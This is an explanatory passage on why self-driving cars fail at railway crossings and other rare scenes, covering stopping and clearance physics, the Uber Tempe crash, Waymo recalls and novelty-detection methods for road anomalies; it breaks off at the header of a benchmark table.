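The 20-second rule does not apply to urban rapid transit that has no connection to the general railway system, which presumably includes the light rail line in Phoenix. Some light rail crossings have gates anyway, as in San Diego, but where the rails run along a street there may be no flashing lights to warn of a train. But street-running trains are slower, and their operators drive largely by sight. For illustration, if an operator takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 1.3 m/s², a train at 35 mph stops in about 120 metres. A car on a street track may therefore be in less danger than one at a gated crossing, even if it gets less warning.

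### What a second of hesitation costs

In a safety report, Waymo (2017) wrote that its vehicles could see up to 300 metres in every direction and that its software read railway crossing gates. The sensors have changed since then, but 300 metres is still a useful round number. A train at 79 mph covers that distance in 8.5 seconds. Seeing the train that far away requires a clear view along the track, which a building or a parked freight car would block.

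How long the car needs depends on how far it has to go. From rest, with steady acceleration $a$, it covers a distance $s$ in time

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2s}{a}}.$$

A car accelerating gently from a stop at 1.5 m/s² takes about 4.5 seconds to move 15 metres. That distance would be long for a single track, but it is realistic for a two-track crossing once it includes the car's own length and a margin beyond the last rail.

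If the car first detects the train at 300 metres, it can therefore wait about four seconds and still just clear the tracks. If it waits five, it has covered only 9 of its 15 metres when the train arrives, and its tail is still in the train's path. Accelerating twice as hard would save only 1.3 seconds, so a powerful motor cannot make up for slow software. Each second of delay adds 35 metres to the distance at which the car must detect the train, which rises from about 160 metres if the car moves at once to about 300 if it takes four seconds to decide.

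If the car reacts to the lights instead, it has at least 20 seconds and can hesitate for more than 15 and still act in time. At a crossing with signals, recognising the flashing lights helps more than doubling the sensor's range.

### Stopping before the tracks

A car that has not yet reached the crossing needs enough distance to stop. Suppose it is travelling at speed $v$ when the lights come on. It covers $v\tau$ during the delay $\tau$ before the brakes act, then slows at a steady rate $a$ and covers another $v^2/(2a)$. It can stop within a distance $d$ only if

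$$d \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 35 mph (15.6 m/s), with a half-second delay before braking, a car needs about 49 metres to stop if it brakes gently at 3 m/s², and about 28 metres if it brakes hard at 6 m/s². A car 40 metres away can stop in time only if it brakes harder than 3 m/s².

Crossing signals have no amber light. They are dark until a train approaches and then flash red, so the three seconds before the gate moves have to serve as the amber. That is just about long enough for a car that is too close to stop gently. At 35 mph, a car 49 metres from the gate reaches it in 3.1 seconds, at about the time the arm starts to fall. It will be off a single track well before the train arrives, provided there is room on the far side.

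The Austin incident fits this description. According to Waymo, the car was travelling at 22 mph (9.8 m/s) about 13 metres before the gate. The table shows the steady braking each choice would have needed from there, assuming the gate stood 15 feet (4.6 metres) from the rail, the usual distance according to FHWA.

| Choice | Braking needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop 15 feet before the gate, as NHTSA advises | 5.7 m/s² | Hard braking in front of any vehicle behind |
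| Stop just short of the gate | 3.7 m/s² | Firm braking, with the car clear of the arm |
| Stop 2.5 metres from the rail, as Waymo reported | 3.2 m/s² | The arm comes down on the car |
| Continue at 22 mph | None | Clear of a single track in about 3 seconds, if the far side is free |

These numbers make Waymo's explanation about the risk from behind harder to accept. Stopping at the gate would have taken only slightly firmer braking than the car used and would have shortened its stopping distance by about 2 metres, so the driver behind would have needed only 2 metres of extra gap, whatever their reaction time. The explanation therefore works only if the vehicle behind was close enough for those 2 metres to matter, and neither BGR nor The Independent gives its position. The explanation is more plausible if the software was aiming to stop the full 15 feet before the gate, because that would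 have required hard braking. Waymo's figure of 13 metres is also approximate. If the car began to slow at 11 metres, it would have needed to brake at 4.4 m/s² to stop at the gate.

Waymo's figure of "more than 2.5 metres" is also open to some doubt. CBS News' *Riders share views on Waymo safety after viral incident videos* quotes John Nohinek, a lawyer who thought the gap in the video looked smaller. The arm came down on the car's roof, which on an ordinary car starts about 2 metres behind the front bumper. If the gate was 4.6 metres from the rail, the bumper was at most 2.6 metres from it. Waymo's figure is therefore just possible, and more plausible if the gate stood further back than usual. But at a standard crossing, a car of normal length cannot stop past the gate and still keep 15 feet from the rail.

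Continuing looks like the best choice on these numbers, assuming the lights had only just come on and the road beyond was clear. But the company would have had to program the car to drive past a flashing red signal. NHTSA tells drivers never to ignore signals, and a company would understandably be reluctant to write an exception. A car that misjudged how long the lights had been on could drive in front of the train.

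The risk of being hit from behind is real, though usually less serious. A crash report submitted to NHTSA (2026) describes a Waymo car that had stopped at an active crossing in Mountain View, California, in February. The gates had just lifted and the lights were still flashing when the SUV behind moved off and hit the car. Nobody reported an injury. A collision with a vehicle still moving at 22 mph could be much worse, but it would still be far less serious than being hit by a train.

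### Why an empty track is not safe

The car in the queue has no flashing lights to react to, so to judge the danger it must estimate how likely a train is to arrive while the car is on the tracks.

Suppose trains come at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and that each arrives independently of the others. The chance that none comes during a time $T$ is $\exp(-\lambda T)$, so the chance of at least one is

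$$P = 1 - \exp(-\lambda T).$$

On a busy line with, for illustration, ten trains an hour, the chance of a train arriving is about 15% within one minute and 92% within fifteen. Under these assumptions, how long the track has already been empty makes no difference, so a car that has sat there safely for ten minutes has the same 15% chance of meeting a train in the next minute as it did in the first.

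A timetable changes this. If trains pass exactly every six minutes, no train will come in the first minute after one passes, but after five and a half minutes, another is certain to come within the next minute. But a machine should not rely much on a timetable. Operation Lifesaver warns that freight trains don't run at fixed times, passenger schedules often change, and a train can come on any track in either direction.

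A working signal is more useful. With ten trains an hour, the chance of one in the next 20 seconds is about 5.4%. If the signal fails to light for one train in 10,000 (another illustrative figure), seeing it dark lowers that chance to roughly one in 185,000. Engineers design the circuits to fail safely, so that a broken rail turns the lights on, but sometimes the lights stay off when a train is coming. Railways must report each of these "activation failures", as they are known in the federal rules, within 15 days.

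So as long as the signal is dark, a car on the tracks has at least 20 seconds to leave. This is plenty for a car that can leave in 4.5 seconds, but it may not be enough for one that is boxed in. If the queue will not move for a minute, the car is safe for the first 20 seconds and exposed for the other 40, and the chance of a train arriving in those 40 seconds is about 10%.

A planner that scores only visible objects misses all of this. Imagine one that adds up, over every object $i$ that perception has detected, the chance $p_i$ of hitting it times the harm $H_i$ that would result:

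$$C = \sum_i p_i H_i.$$

If perception has detected no train, the sum contains no term for one, so being on the track adds nothing to the penalty for staying. Squeezing forward or reversing brings the car closer to other vehicles, so both options carry a penalty. The planner therefore keeps the car on the track, because staying has the lowest total. This is a simplification, since real planners include other terms and rules, but better sensors alone would not fix the problem. The planner needs a penalty for being on rails even when no train is detected, based on how often trains come and how quickly the car could leave.

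Even a visible train can mislead the machine. FHWA describes drivers who see a distant, slow freight train and decide to cross, unaware that a fast passenger train just out of sight has set off the signals. A planner that relied only on a perfect calculation of the freight train's arrival would make the same mistake.

### Comparing the ways out

Once the car is on the tracks, each option has its own risks. A simple way to compare them is by expected harm:

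$$E = p_{\text{train}}H_{\text{train}} + p_{\text{other}}H_{\text{other}}.$$

Official statistics give some idea of how large $H_{\text{train}}$ should be. The FRA counts more than 2,000 incidents and 200 deaths a year at US crossings, or about one death for every ten incidents. Bumping into another car at walking pace almost never kills anyone. The table below therefore assigns 1,000 units of harm to a train strike, 1 to a walking-pace bump, and 2 to a broken gate with damage to the car.

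In this example, the lights are flashing, the entry gate is down behind the car, and there may not be enough room ahead. All the probabilities are made up for illustration.

| Option | Chance of a train strike | Other harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 90% | None | 900 |
| Advance into a gap that may be too short | 30% | 50% chance of a bump | About 300 |
| Reverse, but stop short of the gate | 70% | None | 700 |
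| Reverse through the gate | 2% | Broken gate and damage to the car | 22 |

Reversing without touching the gate does badly because the gate is only about 4.6 metres from the rail, roughly the length of a car. The car's nose would be left at the edge of the track, within reach of the train's overhang. A machine that treats the gate as solid therefore rules out its best option in this example, which is to reverse through it. Breaking the gate would have to be more than a hundred times as bad as assumed here before advancing became the better choice.

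The ranking depends on the situation. If the road ahead is clear, driving forward would be best, and at most crossings no gate would be in the way, because the arms block only the lanes leading onto the tracks. Some crossings also have exit gates, which FHWA says operators either delay or hold open for a car still on the crossing, using sensors in the road. FHWA also says these gates are designed to stay up if the power fails. Pedestrians behind the car would also change the ranking, since hitting one is far worse than a bump.

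Not every gate will break. FHWA describes barrier gates that can stop a pickup truck travelling at 45 mph. A car that backed into one would still be on the tracks, with less time left, so the software would have to distinguish barrier gates from breakable ones or know from its map which kind is there.

To make the comparison, the machine must work out where its bumpers are relative to the rails, how much free road is in front and behind, what the signals are doing, and whether it can still move. It must also be quick. A rough answer after one second is better than a precise one after ten, because the risk of a collision rises while it calculates.

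If the car cannot move, it can reduce the harm by getting its passengers out. Operation Lifesaver tells drivers of stuck vehicles to get everyone out and far away immediately, even with no train in sight, and only then to call the number on the crossing's blue and white sign. A driverless car could unlock its doors and tell the passengers to leave. Evacuating the car does not protect the people on the train, so it is a poor substitute for moving off the tracks when the car can.

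### Waiting until the far side is clear

None of these calculations are needed if the car doesn't stop on the tracks. Operation Lifesaver tells drivers to make sure before crossing that there is enough space on the other side to clear the tracks completely, and to leave at least 15 feet between the vehicle and the nearest rail. A car 4.7 metres long therefore needs at least 9.3 metres of free road beyond the last rail. NHTSA gives similar advice and adds that a driver who has entered the crossing should keep moving.

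The rule follows from the same comparison of harms. Let $q$ be the chance that the queue does not move up in time, $p$ the chance that a train comes while the car is stuck, $H$ the harm of a strike, and $W$ the cost of waiting. Entering is worthwhile only if

$$qpH < W.$$

If the chance of getting stuck for a minute is 5%, the chance of a train is 10%, as in the example above, and a strike counts as 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is about 5 units, or five bumps. The vehicle would risk this to save perhaps half a minute. On a branch line with one train a day, the expected harm falls to about a fortieth of a bump. That is still probably worse than half a minute's delay, since even a small repair costs far more than a few minutes of anyone's time is worth.

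So the machine hardly needs to know how often trains come. Instead of making two difficult estimates, of the queue and of the railway, it can measure the free road ahead. But the space has to be there before the car enters. If the car enters because it predicts that the vehicle in front will move up, it is estimating $q$ again and will sometimes be wrong. Another car can also pull in from a side street and take the space during the crossing, which is a reason to leave more than the minimum.

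If the space beyond the track is free, a car can clear the crossing even when the warning lights come on just as it sets off. Starting from rest 15 feet before a single track, it has to travel about 15 metres before its tail is 15 feet past the far rail. This takes the same 4.5 seconds as before, which leaves more than 15 seconds to spare.

The rule does not help if the software fails to recognise a railway. The Phoenix car drove along the track with plenty of free space ahead.

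## Why do systems that usually drive well fail on rare scenes?

Most of the incidents on railway tracks came without an explanation of what went wrong in the software, but some other failures of self-driving cars are much better documented. Federal investigators reconstructed one fatal crash in steps of a fraction of a second, and Waymo has had to describe several defects in recall filings. None of these cases involves a train, but the same weaknesses could also lead a car onto railway tracks.

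### Training on the average

Engineers train a neural network by giving it examples and adjusting its internal numbers so that its errors become smaller on average. If there are $N$ examples, and $\ell_i$ measures how wrong the network is on example $i$, training reduces

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i.$$

Suppose that one type of scene makes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples. The average then splits into two parts:

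$$L = (1-\varepsilon)L_{\text{common}} + \varepsilon L_{\text{rare}}.$$

If a rare type of scene has frequency $\varepsilon = 1/100{,}000$, a system can handle it wrongly every time, handle everything else correctly, and still be 99.999% accurate. A second system that handles the rare scene correctly but makes two mistakes in every 100,000 ordinary scenes is only 99.998% accurate. The first system scores higher, even if its mistake is to stop on a railway and the second system's mistakes are slightly late lane changes.

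A large network can often fit both the common examples and the rare ones, but ten million training scenes would include only 100 of the rare type. If nearly all of those were in daylight, the network might learn something that works for those examples but fails at dusk.

A large fleet will encounter even rare scenes. In October 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that rate, a scene that comes up once every 100,000 miles would come up about 20 times a week.

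Developers can give the rare scene more weight in training. If they multiply its errors by 1,000, its share of the total weight rises from 0.001% to about 1%. To do this, they must know that the scene type exists and have labelled examples of it. Too much weight can also make the system detect the rare scene when it isn't there and brake unnecessarily.

Companies don't publish their training data, so no outsider can show that averaging caused a particular incident. But averages can also hide rare failures when a company describes its safety record. In late 2025 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, announced a recall over the way its cars behaved around stopped school buses. In the same statement, which The Robot Report published, he said that Waymo's cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, the cars could still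 behave very poorly around school buses, because encounters with them make up a tiny part of all driving.

The average also depends on how often each scene comes up, which changes when a company moves its cars to new places. Engineers call this distribution shift. If the rare scene becomes a hundred times more common, the error rate in the example rises from 0.001% to 0.1% with the same software. In November 2025, Waymo's cars began carrying passengers on freeways, where lane closures and police traffic breaks are part of normal operation. Waymo had presumably trained for them, but it is not publicly known how thoroughly.

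### A pedestrian with no history

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was dark, the road had street lighting, and there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with a human operator on board to supervise. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found from the system's data that it had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away.

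Uber's software labeled each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". The label determined the object's assumed goal, which helped determine its predicted path. For instance, the software predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it, but treated an "other" object as stationary. It also used the object's earlier positions to refine the prediction, but whenever the label changed, it ignored the positions from before the change.

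| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
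| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The label "pedestrian" never appears, but it might not have helped much, because the software also assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could predict that such a pedestrian would cross, but only from consecutive observations with the same label.

A simpler program could have done better by calculating Herzberg's speed and direction from two of her positions and the time between them, a method that works for any object. She was moving steadily across the road and the lidar was recording her position, but each time the system changed her label, it treated her as a new object that had not yet moved. The failure was in the connection between perception and prediction, and systems built from separate parts tend to be weak where those parts connect.

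The car had enough time to stop. The recorded speeds put it about 50 metres from her 2.6 seconds before impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop.

The software first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away and could no longer stop in time. It then suppressed emergency braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After the delay, the system was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Because it was too late for that, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before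 impact.

Even if the car had braked immediately, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39, because under Uber's own limits the braking would still have been building up. If the full 7 m/s² had been available at once, the impact speed would have been under 20 mph.

The operator was the last safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB also criticised Uber for rarely checking on its operators and for going from two operators per car to one.

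Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the label changes and brakes to reduce the severity of a crash it can't avoid. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is plausible, but it is Uber's own claim, and its engineers had by then studied the scene in detail.

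The Uber car was a prototype, and later systems may not share its design, though the risk remains in any system that uses an object's label to predict its path. A maintenance truck on railway wheels would be correctly labelled a vehicle, but software that expects vehicles to follow the road will predict the wrong path for it.

### Two goals and a school bus

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars were stopping for such buses and then driving on while the lights were still flashing.

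NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars sometimes moved off while waiting for a school bus. Waymo wrote the filing and NHTSA published it, so the account is the company's own, but Waymo has a legal duty to describe the defect. Its software already included features to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off.

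A toy planner shows how a change in one part can do this to another. Let $p$ be the estimated chance that the car is blocking a priority vehicle, $B$ the penalty for blocking it, and $M$ the penalty for driving past the bus. The car moves when

$$pB > M.$$

With $B = 10$ and $M = 5$, the car stays stopped as long as $p$ is below 0.5. If the old prediction software put $p$ at 0.3 in this scene and the new version puts it at 0.6, the car drives on. The unchanged penalties were wrong all along, but the mistake had no effect until the input changed. The switch is also sudden, which is typical of brittleness. One repair is to set $M$ above $B$, so that no value of $p$ makes the car drive on. Waymo's actual planner must be far more complicated, but the filing describes a similar remedy, in which the new software does not rank getting out of the way above staying stopped for the bus.

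This was a distribution shift inside the car. The planner was getting predictions unlike those it had received before, even though the streets and buses were the same as in July.

The problem's start date is not entirely clear. Waymo's first known event is from 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went past. The company says it found this event through its own monitoring. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report of a Waymo car driving around a school bus in Atlanta on the same date. That car stopped at first, then passed close to children who were getting off. The two descriptions may refer to the same event, but they don't match well. NHTSA also thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

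Waymo installed the fix across its fleet between 5 and 17 November, before the recall on 10 December. The filing lists 12 traffic citations related to the defect, the last on 14 November, during the rollout.

The school district in Austin had documented more cases than the 12 that Waymo counted. Before the recall, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo about a letter in which the district reported 19 incidents. In the letter, quoted by Government Technology, the district wrote that the company's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". The two counts don't necessarily conflict, because an incident recorded by a bus's camera may not lead to a citation, and Waymo counted only citations that it had traced to this defect.

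Violations continued after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026 and mentions another two days later. In the 12 January incident, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, but it drove on after a remote worker wrongly told it that this was not a school bus with active signals. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while its stop arms were out. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause for either incident.

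### A flood the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down, and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, and that the flood swept the car away.

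In this case, the sensors worked and the car identified the kind of hazard it was facing, but it misjudged how to respond. A car should slow down for a large puddle and stop for a flood. If it is unsure which one it is facing, it may slow down as a compromise, but driving into deep water is dangerous even at low speed. So is creeping onto a railway when the car is only moderately sure that there is room on the far side.

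That explanation is an inference, because Waymo left the cause of the defect blank in the filing, as it did in the school bus recall. The company may simply have set the threshold for stopping too high.

The recall covers 3,791 vehicles. Waymo had no software fix when it filed, so as an interim remedy it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars off higher-speed roads at times and in places where flooding was more likely. This narrows the operational design domain without changing the car's judgement. NHTSA acknowledged the interim remedy and told Waymo to file an amended report once it had a final one.

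The interim remedy may not have been enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. CBS News doesn't give enough detail to tell whether those streets had lower speed limits than the recall addressed, or whether the weather controls missed some storms.

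### Roads that were closed that night

A detailed map can be correct when engineers make it and wrong a month later. Uber made its maps by having people drive a route while sensors recorded the lane markings, kerbs, signals and signs. The software could adapt to small differences between the map and the road. But such a map shows the permanent layout, so it won't show a lane that a crew has closed with cones for one night. The car then has to recognise the closure from its sensors, or someone has to tell it beforehand.

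Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that on 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs that a freeway ramp was closed and into a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. All six zones had been planned in advance, so information about them existed before the cars arrived. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that improved its "awareness and response to freeway closures".

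An outdated map would fit these events well, but the filing doesn't mention one, and the field for the cause is empty again. The cars also failed to act on visible signs, so the map may have been only part of the problem, as with the Phoenix car that drove along the light rail tracks in January.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones marking a closure and entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that on a ride that month, his car sped up as it passed construction signs and lights, with police in the distance. The police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood. It may have been one of the seven.

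Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It decided on a recall on 8 June, and NHTSA received the filing on 17 June. The recall covers all 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. The filing describes the defect as driving into construction zones at speed and attributes it to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

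That "and/or" joins two different failures. One is a perception problem, in which the car doesn't recognise the zone. The other is a conflict between goals, like that of the cars at the school buses, in which the car recognises the zone but drives in to get away from something else, such as a slow truck. The filing doesn't specify how many of the seven belong to each group, or what the other hazards were.

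Waymo installed new software on all of its driverless cars between 16 and 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to allow more remote assistance inside a zone.

The sources disagree on when the cars returned to the freeways. Waymo wrote in an amendment of 2 July that it had begun to resume freeway operations on 25 June. But Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July, and Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, wrote a day later that the cars would be back on Bay Area freeways in the coming days. Both accounts could be right if Waymo restarted on a small scale or without passengers. Waymo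 expanded its freeway service to Austin in September.

In early November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to get past California Highway Patrol units on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers slow the traffic behind them. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from driving or testing its driverless cars on the state's freeways. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The DMV noted that they had done so even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the events of 18 May.

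The order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway service in all its markets. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*, the company said the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. The DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, including that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

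Waymo has since filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over intersections where a person is directing traffic. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the company had already updated its cars for the intersection problem, after a collision involving an officer directing traffic, but was still working on a remedy for the freeway problem.

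Waymo's freeway service was still off on 23 November. That day, the journalist Andrew Hawkins said in a KJZZ interview, *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), that Waymo had already sent its whole fleet an update to address "these exact issues". This conflicts with Engadget's report about the closed lanes, which is more reliable on this point because it distinguishes between the two recalls. Hawkins may have been thinking of the update for manual traffic control.

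### Does a repeated failure mean that the fix was too narrow?

What happened in November may suggest that the June remedy didn't work, and the remedy's wording gives this some support. The car slows down, and responds better to emergency vehicles, "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". Both improvements depend on recognising the zone, which is one of the two things the software had been failing to do, and neither helps if recognition fails again. The better response to emergency vehicles also wouldn't help during a traffic break on an open stretch of freeway, where there is no construction zone to detect.

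The order of events supports the same conclusion, because cars still entered construction zones after each of two rounds of corrections. The April measures dealt with closures and followed incidents on ramps in Phoenix. In May, cars in another region drove between cones into a construction zone on the freeway itself. Waymo then updated the software, and in November cars drove into a closure again.

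But the November cars may have had a different defect. In 2025, a release that changed the prediction software caused the trouble with school buses, and an update between July and November could have undone part of the June fix in a similar way. The new recall for closed lanes doesn't settle this, because a company might file one either for a new defect or because its earlier remedy was inadequate.

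The cars may also have met many more closures, and a count alone can mislead. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* cites the newspaper's analysis of federal data, which found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more of them on the road, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Cars that enter the same closure on the same night are running the same software in the same scene, so it makes more sense to count dates than cars. The filing lists three dates in the first six months or so of freeway service, or about one every two months. From late July to early November there was one publicly known date in a little over three months. If the June fix had changed nothing and the cars met closures as often as before, about 1.6 such dates would be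 expected in that time. Treating them as independent random events gives these chances of seeing exactly one:

| | Fix had no effect | Fix cut the rate by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of closures met per month | 32% | 23% |
| Twice as many closures met per month | 13% | 34% |

With the same exposure, the November incursion is slightly better evidence for a useless fix than for a good one, but with twice the exposure it favours the good fix by more than two to one. The inputs are uncertain because the filing also mentions "other events" that it doesn't list, and there may have been quieter incursions in the autumn. More precise inputs would not help much while the number of closures is unknown.

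The DMV did not need to know the rate to act, because a fix that removed 80% of incursions would still have left some cars driving into road workers' closures. The calculation is relevant to a separate question, whether Waymo's method of correcting one failure at a time is working.

A separate defect better explains at least one of the later school bus violations. The recalled software made the car move off because it calculated that the car was in the way. On 12 January, the car stopped, sent a query about whether the bus's signals were active, and received a wrong answer. The November fix may have worked as Waymo designed it, since it covered only the first cause, though both failures would look the same to a parent at the bus stop. The NTSB hasn't described the events of 14 January in enough detail to show whether they had the same cause.

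The narrow fix seems the most likely explanation for what happened on the freeways, mainly because the June measures depended so heavily on recognising the zone, but this is not established. Testing it would require knowing how many closures Waymo's cars met before and after June, how many they entered, and whether the software had recognised the closure each time. Waymo presumably has most of this data in its logs, but neither its published filings nor the DMV's statement includes it.

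## Can a machine tell that a situation is beyond it?

Waymo's June remedy for construction zones depends on recognising a type of hazard that engineers have already identified. A more general safeguard, called novelty detection or out-of-distribution detection, would raise an alarm whenever a scene is unlike the training data. Engineers would still have to decide what the car should do after the alarm.

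The software computes a score, for the whole image or for each pixel, that is meant to be high for unfamiliar input. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold, which engineers have usually chosen by looking at scores from ordinary scenes. If 5% of those scenes exceed the threshold, the car will raise a false alarm in about one ordinary scene in 20.

### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

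The simplest score uses the network's own confidence. For each of the $K$ classes it has learned, such as car or pedestrian, the network computes a number $z_k$, called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability, and the novelty score is

$$s = 1 - \max_k p_k.$$

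If the logits for car, truck and pedestrian are 4, 1 and 0, the probability of a car is 94% and the score is 0.06. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026), a detector of road anomalies, still uses this formula to make a first map of suspicious pixels.

Softmax discards the overall size of the logits. If all three fall by 3, to 1, −2 and −3, the probabilities stay the same, although the evidence for every class is now much weaker. The energy score keeps that information:

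$$E = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}.$$

The energy is about −4.1 for the first set of logits and −1.1 for the second. Higher energy means the image is less familiar to the model, so the second image looks more suspicious.

A third approach ignores the final classes and looks at the features, the long list of numbers $\phi$ that the network computes just before them. Training images of cars form a cloud in this space, with a centre $\mu_c$ and a spread that a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes. The score is the distance to the nearest cloud:

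$$D = \min_c \sqrt{(\phi-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi-\mu_c)}.$$

The matrix makes the distance depend on direction. If ordinary cars typically vary by 2 units in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 1 unit is normal in the first direction but very suspicious in the second.

Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, use a more flexible version of this idea. They take features from DINOv3, a large vision model that learned from images without labels, and train another network to estimate how likely each feature vector $z$ is for each known class $y$. Weighting these by how common each class is gives

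$$p(z) = \sum_y p(z \mid y)\,P(y),$$

and a low value marks an anomaly. Their method also passes the scores through a segmentation model, which groups pixels into objects, so that one object gets one score and not a scatter of high and low ones.

The fourth score comes from training several networks separately and measuring how much they disagree. Let $\bar{p}$ be the average of the probabilities from $M$ networks, and $H$ the entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The disagreement is

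$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

If one network gives 100% to "vehicle" and another gives 100% to "building", each has zero entropy, but their average is an even split, so $I$ is about 0.69. If both networks give an even split, $I$ is zero because both outputs indicate the same ambiguity in the image. The method takes $M$ times as much computation, and networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

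### Why a network can be confidently wrong

Unless engineers add a class for "none of these", softmax divides 100% of the probability among the known classes, such as cars and buildings, even when the image shows something absent from the training data, like a maintenance truck on railway wheels. Training also pushes the network towards high confidence, because the error keeps shrinking as the probability of the correct class approaches 100%.

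Strange inputs can even raise confidence, because the logits are roughly proportional to the strength of the features. Suppose an ordinary image gives logits of 2 and 0, and therefore a probability of 88% for the first class. An unfamiliar object that triggers the same features three times as strongly gives logits of 6 and 0, and a probability of 99.8%. The energy score is also misleading here, because it falls from about −2.1 to −6.0, and a lower score is supposed to indicate a more familiar input. Distance in feature space would probably detect the object, which is far outside the cloud, but it fails when the network maps an unfamiliar object to the same features as a familiar one.

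### Measuring a detector

A detector's true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of real anomalies for which it raises an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs for which it does so. Lowering the threshold raises both, so researchers use measures that don't depend on one arbitrary choice of threshold:

- FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that detects 95% of the anomalies.
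- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous pixel has a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%.
- Average precision (AP) is based on precision, the share of alarms that are real, and averages it across all levels of recall.

A detector can have an excellent AUROC even when most of its alarms are false. In a comparison by Mu and colleagues, an older method called SML has an AUROC of 96.9% on one benchmark but an AP of only 36.6%. This happens because nearly all pixels are ordinary, so even if only a small share of them are wrongly flagged, they can outnumber the anomalous ones. For the same reason, *ReinSeg* (2026), which looks for anomalies in lidar data, uses AP as its main measure.

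### What current detectors score

Researchers still use two earlier public benchmarks for this task, SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes. SegmentMeIfYouCan has one track for larger anomalies anywhere in the scene and another for small obstacles on the road. Fishyscapes has a set with artificially inserted objects, called Static, and one with real small obstacles, called Lost & Found. The table gives AP and then FPR95, both in percent, as Mu and colleagues report them.

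| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan, larger anomalies | SegmentMeIfYouCan, small obstacles | Fishyscapes Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|
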